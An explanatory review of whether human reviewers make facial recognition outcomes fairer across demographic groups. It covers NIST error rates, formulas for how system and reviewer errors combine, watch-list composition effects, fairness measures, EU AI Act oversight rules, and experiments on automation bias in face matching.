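# Does human review of facial recognition matches reduce unfair outcomes, and how can experiments test it?

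## How facial recognition decisions are made and where a person checks them

Facial recognition software compares pictures of faces to establish whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock their phones, airlines to board passengers, police forces to search for suspects, and shops and stadiums to spot people they have banned. The software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. It generally confuses two different women more often than two different men, and two people born in West Africa more often than two born in Eastern Europe. The usual remedy is to have a reviewer, such as a guard, police officer or shop assistant, compare the pictures and decide whether the software was right before anyone acts. Companies, police forces and legislators rely on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, in the hope that this also makes the results fairer, and experiments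 can test whether it does.

### From two pictures to a match

Every facial recognition decision starts with two pictures. The probe is the new one, such as a photo taken at a door or a frame from a video. The reference image is already on file. The software finds and straightens the face in each picture. A neural network, which is a program that gets its settings from training on huge numbers of faces, then turns each face into a list of numbers called a template. The network is trained to produce similar templates for two pictures of the same person, even in different light or some years apart, and dissimilar templates for two different people. Comparing the templates gives a single number, the similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen value, the threshold, the system declares a match.

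The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of facial recognition. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) says that each developer has its own scale for the score, with some running from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000. The score is not a probability, so a reviewer who sees 0.9 on the screen cannot conclude that there is a 90% chance of a true match.

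The system can wrongly match pictures of two different people, called a false match, or fail to match two pictures of the same person, called a false non-match. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) defines the false match rate as the share of comparisons between different people that end in a match, and the false non-match rate as the share of comparisons of the same person that do not. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so whoever runs the system has to choose a balance between them. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 policy report from the Federation of American Scientists, gives figures for the system that performed best on police mugshots in March 2026. With the threshold set for one false match in a million, it missed one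 true match in 500. Mugshots are easy to match, though, and the same system missed about one in 30 when the probe images came from a kiosk camera.

The choice of threshold can depend on security and on workload, since a lower threshold sends more cases to reviewers. A system normally applies the same threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the probe image. If images of different people score higher against each other in one group than in another, the same threshold produces more false matches in that group.

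### One comparison or a whole database

In a one-to-one check, or verification, a person claims an identity, for instance by presenting a badge, and the system compares the probe with the reference image for that identity. In a database search, or identification, nobody claims an identity, and the system compares the probe with all the reference images it holds.

A search compares one face with many, so it has many more chances of a false match than a one-to-one check. If each comparison has a false match rate FMR and the database holds N people, the probability that a search for someone who is not in it returns at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR when the result is small. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother of NIST (2026) applies this formula to a casino with a list of 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, one innocent visitor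 in 2,000 sets off an alert, so 10,000 visitors a day produce five false alerts. A search therefore needs a higher threshold than a one-to-one check for the same level of security, as Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. Some search algorithms keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the database grows, so the formula does not fit them and their searches have to be tested separately.

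The makeup of the database also affects who is falsely matched. Grother gives a hypothetical example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women and 1 in 10 million between two men, and there are no false matches between women and men. Searching it for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not on file produces about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men, even though women make up only a fifth of the database.

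Searches also differ in what the reviewer receives. With a threshold, the system returns only the faces that score high enough, and often there are none. Police investigators have traditionally searched without a threshold. Their systems return a candidate list, which is a fixed number of the most similar faces in ranked order, whatever their scores. If the person in the probe is not in the database, every face on the list is the wrong person. The software's false alarm rate is then 100%, and the reviewer has to reject them all.

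### Two places to put a reviewer

*A Human in the Loop is Not Enough* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samadi and colleagues, 2020) is a position paper that questioned whether a human check makes facial recognition fairer. It includes two settings that illustrate the options.

The first is building access. A camera at the entrance photographs each person who wants to come in, and the system compares the photo with those of people who have permission to enter. A false non-match turns away an employee, while a false match admits a stranger. Nearly everyone at the door has permission to enter, so the errors people encounter will usually be false non-matches.

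The second is a watch list, a database of people whom an organisation wants to find or keep out. A camera at a stadium gate photographs everyone who passes, and the system searches the list for each face. A false match can get an innocent person stopped, questioned or thrown out, while a false non-match lets a listed person through. NIST describes such systems as handling tens of thousands of people a day, almost none of whom are on the list.

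When facial recognition controls a workplace door, the natural arrangement is for the system to admit anyone it matches to an employee and to call a guard when it finds no match. The guard can then let in an employee whom the system wrongly refused, but may also let in a stranger whom it rightly refused. The guard never sees a stranger whom the system admitted by mistake. Having a guard check matches as well would fix this, but someone would have to look at every employee every day and would find almost no mistakes.

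With a watch list, a reviewer normally checks only the matches, because checking every non-match would mean comparing the whole crowd with the list by eye, which is the work the system is meant to save. The reviewer can therefore dismiss a false alert before anyone is stopped, or dismiss a true one by mistake, but cannot catch a listed person whom the system missed. Most alerts can also be false, even when the system rarely errs. If one real cheat a week walked into Grother's casino and set off an alert, staff would get 36 alerts that week, 35 of them false. A reviewer who accepted every alert because the system is wrong in only one of a million comparisons would be wrong about 35 of those 36.

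### What official tests show about groups

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the results page of its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, reports error rates by region of birth, sex and age for the algorithms that developers submit. NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which its records don't include. For each algorithm, NIST sets a threshold that gives 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then measures the false match rate within each group, using pairs of people of the same sex, age band and region of birth. The current table of one-to-one results dates from March 2025.

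In those results, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises them, the most accurate system falsely matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, but only about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men between 35 and 50, a 358-fold difference. The differences are smaller when averaged over broader groups. Among the ten best systems, the false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35. Grother presents a March 2023 algorithm with a similar spread, from one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 to one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. Its rate was also high for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, at about one in 200.

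In database searches, the differences between groups vary even more from product to product. For its search test, NIST set each algorithm's threshold to produce a false alarm in one of every 500 searches for East European women who were not on file. At that setting, one algorithm's false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or two in every five searches. The test database held more than three times as many East Asian as East European women, but that explains only a small part of the difference. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. A buyer cannot infer from good overall accuracy that a product treats groups alike, because the most accurate one-to-one system had the 358-fold spread.

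False non-match rates differ much less between groups than false match rates do, and the differences come mostly from poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of dark skin or pictures taken with the camera at the wrong height for a very tall person. Better cameras and lighting can help. False match rates, however, differ between groups even when the portraits are excellent. NIST says one likely cause is that the training data contain too few faces from some groups. Consistent with this, some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces.

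These numbers may not apply to a shop or a street. The Federation of American Scientists warns that estimates for small groups are noisy, that a ratio of two noisy estimates is noisier still, and that wrongly labelled photographs may be more common in some countries than in others. It also quotes Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading vendor, who puts the difference between racial groups in practice at a factor of about 1.5. Klare gave that figure in private communication, and I would not use it to dispute NIST's measurements, which rest on more than a billion pairs of pictures. But NIST's portraits are of passport quality, and nobody has a large labelled collection of surveillance pictures on which to repeat the measurements.

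This pattern has different consequences in the two settings. With a watch list, the large differences in false match rates affect bystanders, who are more likely to be wrongly stopped if they belong to a group with a high rate. At a door, a high false match rate mainly makes it easier for a stranger to pass as an employee of the same group, which is a problem for the building's owner. Employees are harmed by false non-matches, and those rates differ little between groups unless the camera is bad.

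### The claim, and who relies on it

The claim being tested is that human review makes outcomes fairer, meaning that the error rates of different groups are closer together after the reviewer decides than before. Two measures of this are the group ratio, which is one group's error rate divided by another's, and the group gap, which is one rate minus the other. They can give different results. If the error rate falls from 4% to 2% for women and from 2% to 1% for men, the gap halves from two percentage points to one, but the ratio is unchanged because women's error rate is still twice men's.

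Developers rely on the claim. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that company guidelines, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, commonly advise adding a human in the loop. Police forces rely on it when they describe a match as a lead for an officer to check. Grother lists human review, together with other information about the case, as a way to mitigate false matches in searches.

He also argues that software now far outperforms people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the person is tired, hurried, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. People may still do better with faces they know well, with twins and siblings, and at ruling out a match because of a small feature that appears in only one picture. The Federation of American Scientists goes further and calls a human in the loop insufficient, because the software tends to make mistakes on hard cases, where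 people may be unable to correct it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) examines such oversight as a means to fairness. Paragraph 5 of the article adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which covers the recognition of people at a distance. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An explanatory recital, reproduced on the AI Act Explorer website, makes this requirement less demanding, since one of the two may be the person who operates the system and automatic log entries could be enough to prove the separate checks.

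The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where two checks are deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not cover settings where a false match can lead to arrest or detention. It probably doesn't cover building access either, because another recital in the AI Act Explorer excludes from remote identification any system whose sole purpose is to confirm someone's identity for security access to premises. The requirement for two reviewers therefore applies most clearly to private watch lists, such as a stadium's.

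The rule does not apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it by amending the Act days before that date.

### What a reviewer brings to the task

Human review helps only as far as the reviewer can tell faces apart, and people, like the software, do this better for some groups than for others. The own-race effect is the tendency to tell apart faces of one's own race more accurately than faces of other races. A reviewer subject to it could miss false matches in the same groups where the software produces most of them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's answer even when one's own judgement would have been better. Reviewers who did this would approve the software's false matches,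 and its differences in accuracy between groups would remain.

The figure that matters most on a watch list is the wrongful acceptance rate, the share of the system's false matches that the reviewer accepts as true. A reviewer may have a high one because of poor eyesight for faces or because of a readiness to say "same", and researchers separate these with two measures from signal detection theory. Both start from how often the reviewer answers "same" to pairs that do show one person (the hit rate, H) and to pairs that do not (the false alarm rate, F). Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer tells the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion, c, is how inclined the reviewer is to give either answer, and a negative value means a leaning towards "same". Edakoth and colleagues give the formulas, in which z converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve:

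d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose one guard answers "same" for 90% of true pairs and 10% of false ones, and a second guard does so for 97% of true pairs and 25% of false ones. Both have a d′ of about 2.56, so they are equally good at telling faces apart. But the first guard's criterion is 0 and the second's is about −0.6, so the second accepts two and a half times as many false matches.

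## How the system's errors and the reviewer's errors combine for each group

With a watch list, staff wrongly stop an innocent passer-by only if the system declares a false match and the reviewer then accepts it. In each group, the rate of wrongful actions (W) is therefore the system's false match rate (F) multiplied by the reviewer's wrongful acceptance rate (A):

W = F × A

F here is the share of innocent passers-by whom the system matches to anyone on the list, so it already reflects how long the list is. Dividing the result for group 2 by the result for group 1 gives the group ratio after review:

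W₂ / W₁ = (F₂ / F₁) × (A₂ / A₁)

The ratio after review is the system's ratio times the reviewer's ratio. Reviewers who catch the same share of false matches in both groups leave the ratio unchanged, however many they catch. They lower it only if they catch a larger share in the group for which the system does worse.

### A watch list example

Suppose 100,000 innocent people from each group walk past a camera, and the system falsely matches 10 from group 1 and 50 from group 2. The table shows how many of these falsely matched people staff would stop, depending on the share of false matches that reviewers reject.

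| Share of false matches rejected | Wrongly stopped, group 1 | Wrongly stopped, group 2 | Group ratio | Group gap (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| 80% in both groups | 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 90% in group 1, 70% in group 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| 90% in group 1, 10% in group 2 | 1 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| 80% in group 1, 96% in group 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If reviewers reject 80% of the false matches in both groups, the gap shrinks from 40 people to 8 but the ratio stays at 5. If they reject 90% in group 1 and only 70% in group 2, as might happen if most reviewers belong to group 1 and are subject to the own-race effect, the ratio triples to 15. Both groups are still better off than without review, since reviewers spare 35 people in group 2 and 9 in group 1. Whether this review made the outcome fairer depends on whether fairness is measured by the gap, which falls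 to 14 people, or by the ratio.

The gap is much easier to reduce than the ratio. It falls whenever reviewers reject a larger number of false matches in group 2 than in group 1. Because group 2 starts with five times as many false matches, its rejection rate only has to be more than a fifth of group 1's. The gap grows only when reviewers reject a far larger share of false matches in group 1, such as 90% against 10% in group 2.

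If the system produces false matches five times as often for group 2 as for group 1, reviewers must accept them one-fifth as often for the final rates to be equal. For example, if they accept 20% of false matches in group 1, they can accept only 4% in group 2. They could do this by being much better at telling group 2's faces apart. To accept 90% of true matches in both groups, they would need a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.0 for group 2, compared with 2.1 for group 1. They could instead be stricter with group 2, but at a d′ of 2.1 they would then accept only about 65% of its true matches and miss many more of its members who are on the watchlist.

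Some real systems start with a far larger imbalance. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the tool that police use to search the Police National Database. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that the tool produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that these figures come from a lower setting of the tool, and that the Home Office has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. At the rates in the test, if reviewers had rejected half of the false matches for white subjects, they would have had to reject 99.6% of those for black subjects to make the outcomes equal. They could hardly have aimed for that without knowing about the imbalance, and according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical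 Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), even the data protection regulator had only just heard of it.

### Errors at the door, and errors the reviewer adds

The same multiplication applies to employees at a building entrance. An employee stays outside only if the system produces a false non-match and the guard also fails to recognise them. Suppose employees from each group attempt 10,000 entries, and the system wrongly refuses 20 in group 1 and 40 in group 2. This ratio of 2 is realistic, since *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found that false non-match rates usually differ between groups by a factor of less than 3. If the guard lets in 90% of the refused employees in both groups, 2 and 4 remain outside, and the ratio is still 2. If the guard lets in 95% of group 1 and 80% of group 2, 1 and 8 remain outside, and the ratio rises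 to 8.

Grother and colleagues also note that a second attempt often corrects a false non-match. If people can try again before the guard gets involved, the product needs another factor, the chance that the second attempt also fails. A second attempt may not help both groups equally. Someone who blinked will probably get in on the second try, but a camera that underexposes someone's dark skin may do so again.

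The group most often wrongly refused at a door may not be the group most often wrongly matched to a watch list. If a system generally gives one group higher scores, that group gets more false matches but fewer false non-matches. Grother and colleagues cite a study of US mugshots that found this pattern for African Americans compared with white Americans. Women can get more of both errors than men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) shows score distributions for ArcFace, a widely used open-source system, among white, African American and Asian people. In all three populations, pictures of two different women scored higher than pictures of two different men, while two pictures of the same woman scored lower than two pictures of the same man.

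So far the reviewer has only removed errors. But a reviewer can also overrule the system when it is right, and these new errors have to be added:

error rate after review = E × a + (1 − E) × b

E is the system's error rate among the decisions under review, a is the share of its errors that the reviewer fails to correct, and b is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Because E is usually tiny, b can affect the final error rate more than E or a does. If the guard also checked the employees whom the system had admitted and wrongly turned away 1% of them, then in group 1 the guard would let in 18 of the 20 employees whom the system had refused but turn away about 100 whom it had admitted. Any difference between groups in the guard's own mistakes would then largely determine which group is wrongly turned away more often.

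Normally the guard sees only the people the system refuses, so the guard can add errors only by letting in strangers. Suppose the system falsely matches 1 in 100,000 strangers from group 1 and 50 in 100,000 from group 2, and the guard lets in 5% of the strangers the system refuses. Then 5.001% of strangers from group 1 get in, and 5.05% from group 2. The ratio between the groups falls from 50 to 1.01, but only because the guard lets in so many strangers from both. Strangers from group 1 get in about 5,000 times as often as they would without the guard, and strangers from group 2 about 100 times as often.

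With a watch list, the reviewer adds errors by dismissing true matches. If the system misses 5% of listed people and the reviewer dismisses 10% of the true alerts, 14.5% of listed people go undetected. A reviewer who rejects nearly every alert will have a very low wrongful acceptance rate, so that rate means little without the share of true matches the reviewer accepts.

### Why reviewers get the hardest pairs

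The product formula is exact only if the reviewer's wrongful acceptance rate is measured on the false matches that the system produces. Multiplying the system's rate from an official test by the reviewer's rate from a test with randomly paired photographs treats the two as independent. This would make review look better than it is, because a system's false matches are far from random pairs.

In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) ran five commercial face recognition algorithms on pictures of 333 volunteers. All five gave higher similarity scores to two different people of the same race and gender than to two people who differed in both. The iris recognition algorithm they tested as a control did not. Race and gender accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the face scores, but false matches come from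 the extreme top of the score range, where a small shift has a large effect on the number of false matches. Recalculating the scores without the components linked to race and gender reduced the tendency to score people of the same group higher, but also made it harder to separate pictures of the same person from pictures of different people, so developers would have to give up some accuracy to eliminate that tendency.

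In NIST's search tests, a false match was perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely between people of different sex or region of birth than between people who shared both. Grother and colleagues cite a US government study in which pairing people by age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as pairing them at random.

A guard comparing two photographs can immediately reject a pair that shows a young man and an old woman. The system has already rejected nearly all such pairs, so the alerts mostly show two people of the same sex, race and rough age. Suppose a guard wrongly accepts 1% of pairs from different groups and 25% of pairs from the same group. In a test where four-fifths of the pairs are from different groups, the guard's wrongful acceptance rate is about 6%. If 95% of the false alerts at work are same-group pairs, the guard's rate there is about 24%. Later sections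 give measured rates for the look-alikes that real systems select.

The threshold also links the system's error rate to the reviewer's. Raising it removes the less similar pairs first, so a stricter system should produce fewer false matches, but the remaining ones should be harder for the reviewer to dismiss. Lowering it adds false matches, and may add more for some groups than others. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* describes tests of a live system used by London's Metropolitan Police. A significant imbalance appeared only at lower thresholds, where more black subjects than Asian or white subjects had false matches.

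An organisation that trusts its reviewers may well choose a lower threshold to catch more of the people on its list. Comparing results with and without review at the same threshold is then misleading. For example, a higher threshold without review might produce 1 false match in one group and 5 in the other, while the lower threshold produces 10 and 50. If reviewers cut those to 2 and 10, each group still has twice as many false matches as it would have had at the higher threshold, though the organisation gets more true matches.

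It is harder to say whether reviewers also struggle most with the group that has the most false matches. NIST attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity, and if the faces are more alike, people should also find them harder to tell apart. But where the cause is a shortage of the group's faces in the training data, a reviewer who grew up among that group might easily see differences that the software misses, and review would reduce the ratio. A reviewer with little exposure to those faces would miss the differences too. The answer may therefore depend as much on who the reviewers are as on which software is used.

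This also means the most accurate algorithm is not always the best one to give a reviewer. If one algorithm produces 20 false matches and reviewers accept 40% of them, staff wrongly stop 8 people. If another produces 50 false matches but reviewers accept only 10%, staff wrongly stop 5. The abstract of a talk on the seminar website World Wide suggests designing algorithms for how well the human and the algorithm perform together.

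Some police searches apply no threshold and always return a list of candidates, so every search for someone who is not on file returns false matches. F is then 1 in every group, and the ratio between groups after review equals the reviewer's ratio. For this reason, Grother and colleagues call differences in the software's false match rates "immaterial" in such searches.

### How the make-up of the list shifts false matches

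Since people are mostly mistaken for others of their own group, an innocent person's risk depends on how many people of that group are on the list. Researchers call this the watch list imbalance effect. For a passer-by who is a woman, the false match rate is approximately:

F(women) = (women on the list × rate between two women) + (men on the list × rate between a woman and a man)

This is the two-group version of a formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, which adds one such term for each group on the list. To illustrate how strong the effect can be, suppose the list has 1,000 people and the system's false match rate is 4 in a million between two women, 1 in a million between two men and 0.2 in a million between a woman and a man.

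| People on the list | False matches per 100,000 women | False matches per 100,000 men | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 women, 100 men | 362 | 28 | 12.9 |
| 500 women, 500 men | 210 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 250 women, 750 men | 115 | 80 | 1.4 |
| 100 women, 900 men | 58 | 92 | 0.6 |

Every row uses the same software. It puts women at a clear disadvantage on a balanced list and men at a disadvantage on a list that is 90% male.

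Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, observed this reversal when they ran ArcFace on real photographs of about 13,000 people. In this set, women's false match rate was almost four times men's, and the rate between a woman and a man was about ten times lower than between two people of the same sex. On a balanced list, women had more false matches. When the list was 75% male, the two rates were nearly identical, and when it was 90% male, the men's rate was higher. The formula somewhat overestimated the number of false matches but predicted the ratio between women and men very closely. So a system with identical one-to-one error rates for all groups can still treat them unequally in a search. For example, if police stop and arrest one group more often, that group will probably be over-represented on their lists, and its innocent members will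 get more of the false matches.

The makeup of a list can also make a product look less unequal than it is. NIST's test database contained 27,994 East European women and only 10,675 West African women. With one algorithm, a search for a West African woman who was not in the database was still about 19 times as likely to produce a false match as the same kind of search for an East European woman. After adjusting for the smaller number of West African women, the difference per comparison is about 50-fold. If a buyer used that algorithm with a mostly West African list, the imbalance would be much larger than the search results suggest.

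The number of people stopped also depends on who walks past the camera. NIST treats this as a separate factor, since searching for members of one group more often produces more false matches in that group, even if the risk per search stays the same. Putting cameras mainly in one group's neighbourhood would have this effect. Search algorithms whose false match rate stays constant as the list grows are again an exception to the formula, and NIST says they also reduce the differences between groups. Grother and colleagues found several products whose differences in false matches were too small to detect. An operator worried about fairness may be safer buying one of these than relying on reviewers to correct a product with larger differences.

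Drozdowski and colleagues suggest balancing lists with synthetic faces as another possible remedy. The extra faces cannot protect anyone already at risk, and they could equalise the rates only by giving the under-represented group more false matches.

### When to use the ratio and when to use the gap

The ratio suits questions of discrimination. If members of one group are five times as likely to be thrown out of a shop by mistake, they have a grievance even if such mistakes are rare, and halving everyone's risk doesn't resolve it. The ratio is also convenient for experiments. Researchers can measure the reviewer's ratio without knowing how often the system errs, provided they use the kind of false matches the system produces, and then multiply it by the system's ratio. To calculate the gap, they need the system's actual error rates.

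Comparing groups by the gap between their error rates can also hide large inequalities in false matches. Howard and colleagues tested a fairness score that combines the largest gap in false match rates with the largest gap in false non-match rates, where 1 is perfectly fair. More than 95% of the 126 algorithms they examined scored between 0.9 and 1. False match rates are so much smaller than false non-match rates that they had almost no effect on the score. They typically made up half of the result only when given a weight of about 99%. A score based on ratios did not have this problem and ranged from about 2 to 26.

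The gap is better for counting harm because it shows how many more people in one group suffer the error, and therefore how many a remedy could spare. It also stays small when rates are close to zero, while the ratio can become very large. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes how an algorithm with almost no errors for one group and few for another can look less fair than one that is worse for both. Review makes this more likely because it lowers all the rates. In the example with 1 and 15 wrongful stops, one more stop in group 1 would cut the ratio from 15 to 7.5 but the gap only from 14 to 13. With no stops in group 1, the ratio would be undefined.

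ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024), the international standard for measuring such differences, includes both measures for two groups. For more than two, one of its options divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. This result isn't comparable with a simple ratio. For two equally weighted groups, it is the square root of that ratio, so a fivefold difference appears as about 2.2. In their presentation *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, Vemury and Howard (2022) report that the drafters deprecated scores that combine false matches and false non-matches. They also stress that the social harm from each error depends on how the system is used.

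For false refusals at a door, the gap between groups' rates is usually more informative than the ratio. The harm is a short delay, so employees mainly care how often it happens. Someone who enters once a day on 250 days a year, with a false refusal rate of 0.4%, will need the guard about once a year, while a colleague with a rate of 0.2% will need the guard about once every two years. Describing this as a ratio of 2 makes the difference sound worse than it is. If the guard then sends people home and they lose a day's pay, the ratio deserves more attention.

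For wrongful stops and arrests, both measures are necessary. The gap shows whether review spares people in the worse-off group, and the ratio shows whether that group still bears a disproportionate share of the mistakes. Both need to be read alongside the error rates themselves because, as Howard and colleagues point out, a system that declares every pair of faces a non-match has identical error rates for all groups. The same would be true of a reviewer who rejected every alert.

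## Experiments in which reviewers are shown the system's answer

A reviewer who gets an alert knows that the system has declared a match. This knowledge could raise the wrongful acceptance rate, even if the reviewer is good at telling faces apart. Psychologists have tested how strong the effect is by showing people pairs of faces with an answer, "same" or "different", supposedly from a facial recognition system. Some of the answers are wrong, and the researchers measure how often people agree with them.

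### Wrong labels change people's answers

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) report three experiments at the University of Kent, each with 30 students. They modelled the task on passport control, where officers supervise automatic gates. Each student compared 210 pairs of photos, only 15 of which showed two different people. Each pair combined a plain portrait with a student ID photo. A coloured label next to the faces read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for 20%.

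In the first experiment, students were told to ignore the labels, but the labels still affected their accuracy. They judged 81% of pairs of the same person correctly when the label was right and 72% when it was wrong. For pairs of different people, the figures were 69% and 61%. In the second experiment, students were told to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong, which is closer to what an employer would tell a guard. They accepted 31% of pairs of different people as the same person when the label was "unresolved" and 52% when it was "same".

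In their third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann first built up the students' trust in the labels. The labels contained no errors for the first two-thirds of the session, and in the first third the students were also told after each answer whether they had been correct. When wrong labels appeared in the last third, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of this kind, so the figure is based on 30 answers. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because a good system also gives reviewers a long run of right answers before a wrong one.

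A label might have this effect by distracting people from the faces or by making them more inclined to agree with it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used signal detection measures to distinguish these explanations. Distraction should lower sensitivity, while a greater inclination to agree should shift only the criterion.

They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343, after excluding those who misjudged pairs of celebrities. The volunteers rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain that they belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. Some volunteers saw no labels, some saw labels supposedly from a computer, and some saw labels supposedly from a human. Half of the labels were wrong. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of the people who saw labels and "different"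 for the other half, which separated the effect of the label from the difficulty of the pair.

Volunteers accepted 25% of the pairs of different people as matches when the label was "same", 17% when it was "different" and 19% when there was no label. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.24 with "same" labels and 1.38 with "different" ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Their criterion was 0.05 with "same" labels and 0.27 with "different" ones, so the labels changed how ready they were to say "same" without making them noticeably worse at telling faces apart. The effect was the same whether the label was attributed to a human or a computer, although 18% of those asked distrusted other people's ability to identify someone and only 8% distrusted a computer's. Choosing reviewers who are good at telling faces apart should reduce mistakes, but the system's answer may sway those reviewers too.

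In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with 150 people. For one group, they drew a mask over the lower part of one face in every pair. The criterion differed between "same" and "different" labels by 0.21 without masks, almost exactly as in the earlier study, and by 0.45 with masks. People who saw masked faces accepted 33% of pairs of different people when the label was "same" and 13% when it was "different". They were just as confident as people who saw whole faces, so they apparently didn't notice how much they were relying on the label.

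One possible remedy is to tell reviewers how often the system is wrong. In a second study, with 497 people, Barragan and colleagues told some that the system was right 65% of the time and others that it was right 95% of the time, though half of its answers were wrong. On masked faces, the criterion differed between "same" and "different" labels by 0.16 and 0.25 in the two groups, less than in the first study. Barragan and colleagues conclude that training reviewers to expect errors may help. But the smaller difference came largely from how people treated "different" labels. When the label was "same", they still accepted 29% and 32% of pairs of different people, compared with 33% in the first study. The comparison is rough because the first masked group had only 50 people, but it suggests that a warning may do little for an innocent person whom a watch list system has falsely matched.

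### Aided people do better than before but worse than the system

These studies had three weaknesses. The systems were invented and far less accurate than real ones. When the researchers decided which answers would be wrong, they did not consider which pairs are hard for a system. They also did not measure how well the same people did without help. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) addressed all three weaknesses in five experiments.

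They recruited people in the UK online and gave them the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, a set of 168 pairs of photos that both people and older algorithms find difficult. Half of the pairs show the same person and half show two different people. Each participant judged 84 pairs alone and then the other 84 with an extra line that began "Computer says". For a control group, the line read "offline" throughout.

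The answers came from a simulation based on a real neural network developed at the University of Surrey. The network got all 168 pairs right, so Carragher and Hancock added errors. They reversed its answers on the pairs whose similarity scores were closest to its threshold, meaning those it had come nearest to getting wrong. In the first experiment, the simulated system got two of 84 pairs wrong, one showing the same person and one showing different people. The participants knew that it was 97.6% accurate.

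With the system's help, people's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5%, while the control group stayed at 75%. Anyone who had copied all the system's answers would have scored 97.6%. At 83.5% accuracy, people made about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs. The system made only two, so people must have made at least about 12 of their mistakes by overruling it when it was right. They were also poor at catching its errors. When the system wrongly labelled two different people as the same, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than when people saw no label.

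Carragher and Hancock then varied the system and what people knew about it. The table shows the average share of pairs that people judged correctly in each version of the experiment.

| Version of the system | People | Alone | With its help | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53 | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Answer and similarity score | 48 | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Good system, accuracy stated | 45 | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% |
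| Good system, accuracy not stated | 52 | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% |
| Poor system, accuracy stated | 46 | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% |
| Poor system, accuracy not stated | 49 | 76.0% | 75.0% | 54.8% |
| Errors only on easy pairs | 38 | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors only on hard pairs | 47 | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% |

Neither adding a similarity score nor stating the system's accuracy made a reliable difference. The poor system did not make people perform worse, even when they were told only that it was right on "most" pairs. They evidently noticed that it was unreliable and gave its answers less weight.

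In an experiment by Carragher and Hancock, seeing a wrong answer from the system made people less accurate even on easy pairs of faces. The experiment tested a common argument for human review, that any person would spot the silly mistakes software sometimes makes. The system was wrong only on pairs that at least 89% of people judge correctly without help. The researchers expected people to correct these errors, follow the system on everything else and so beat it. Instead, people scored 82.9% against the system's 90.5%, and did no better than those whose system failed on the hardest pairs.

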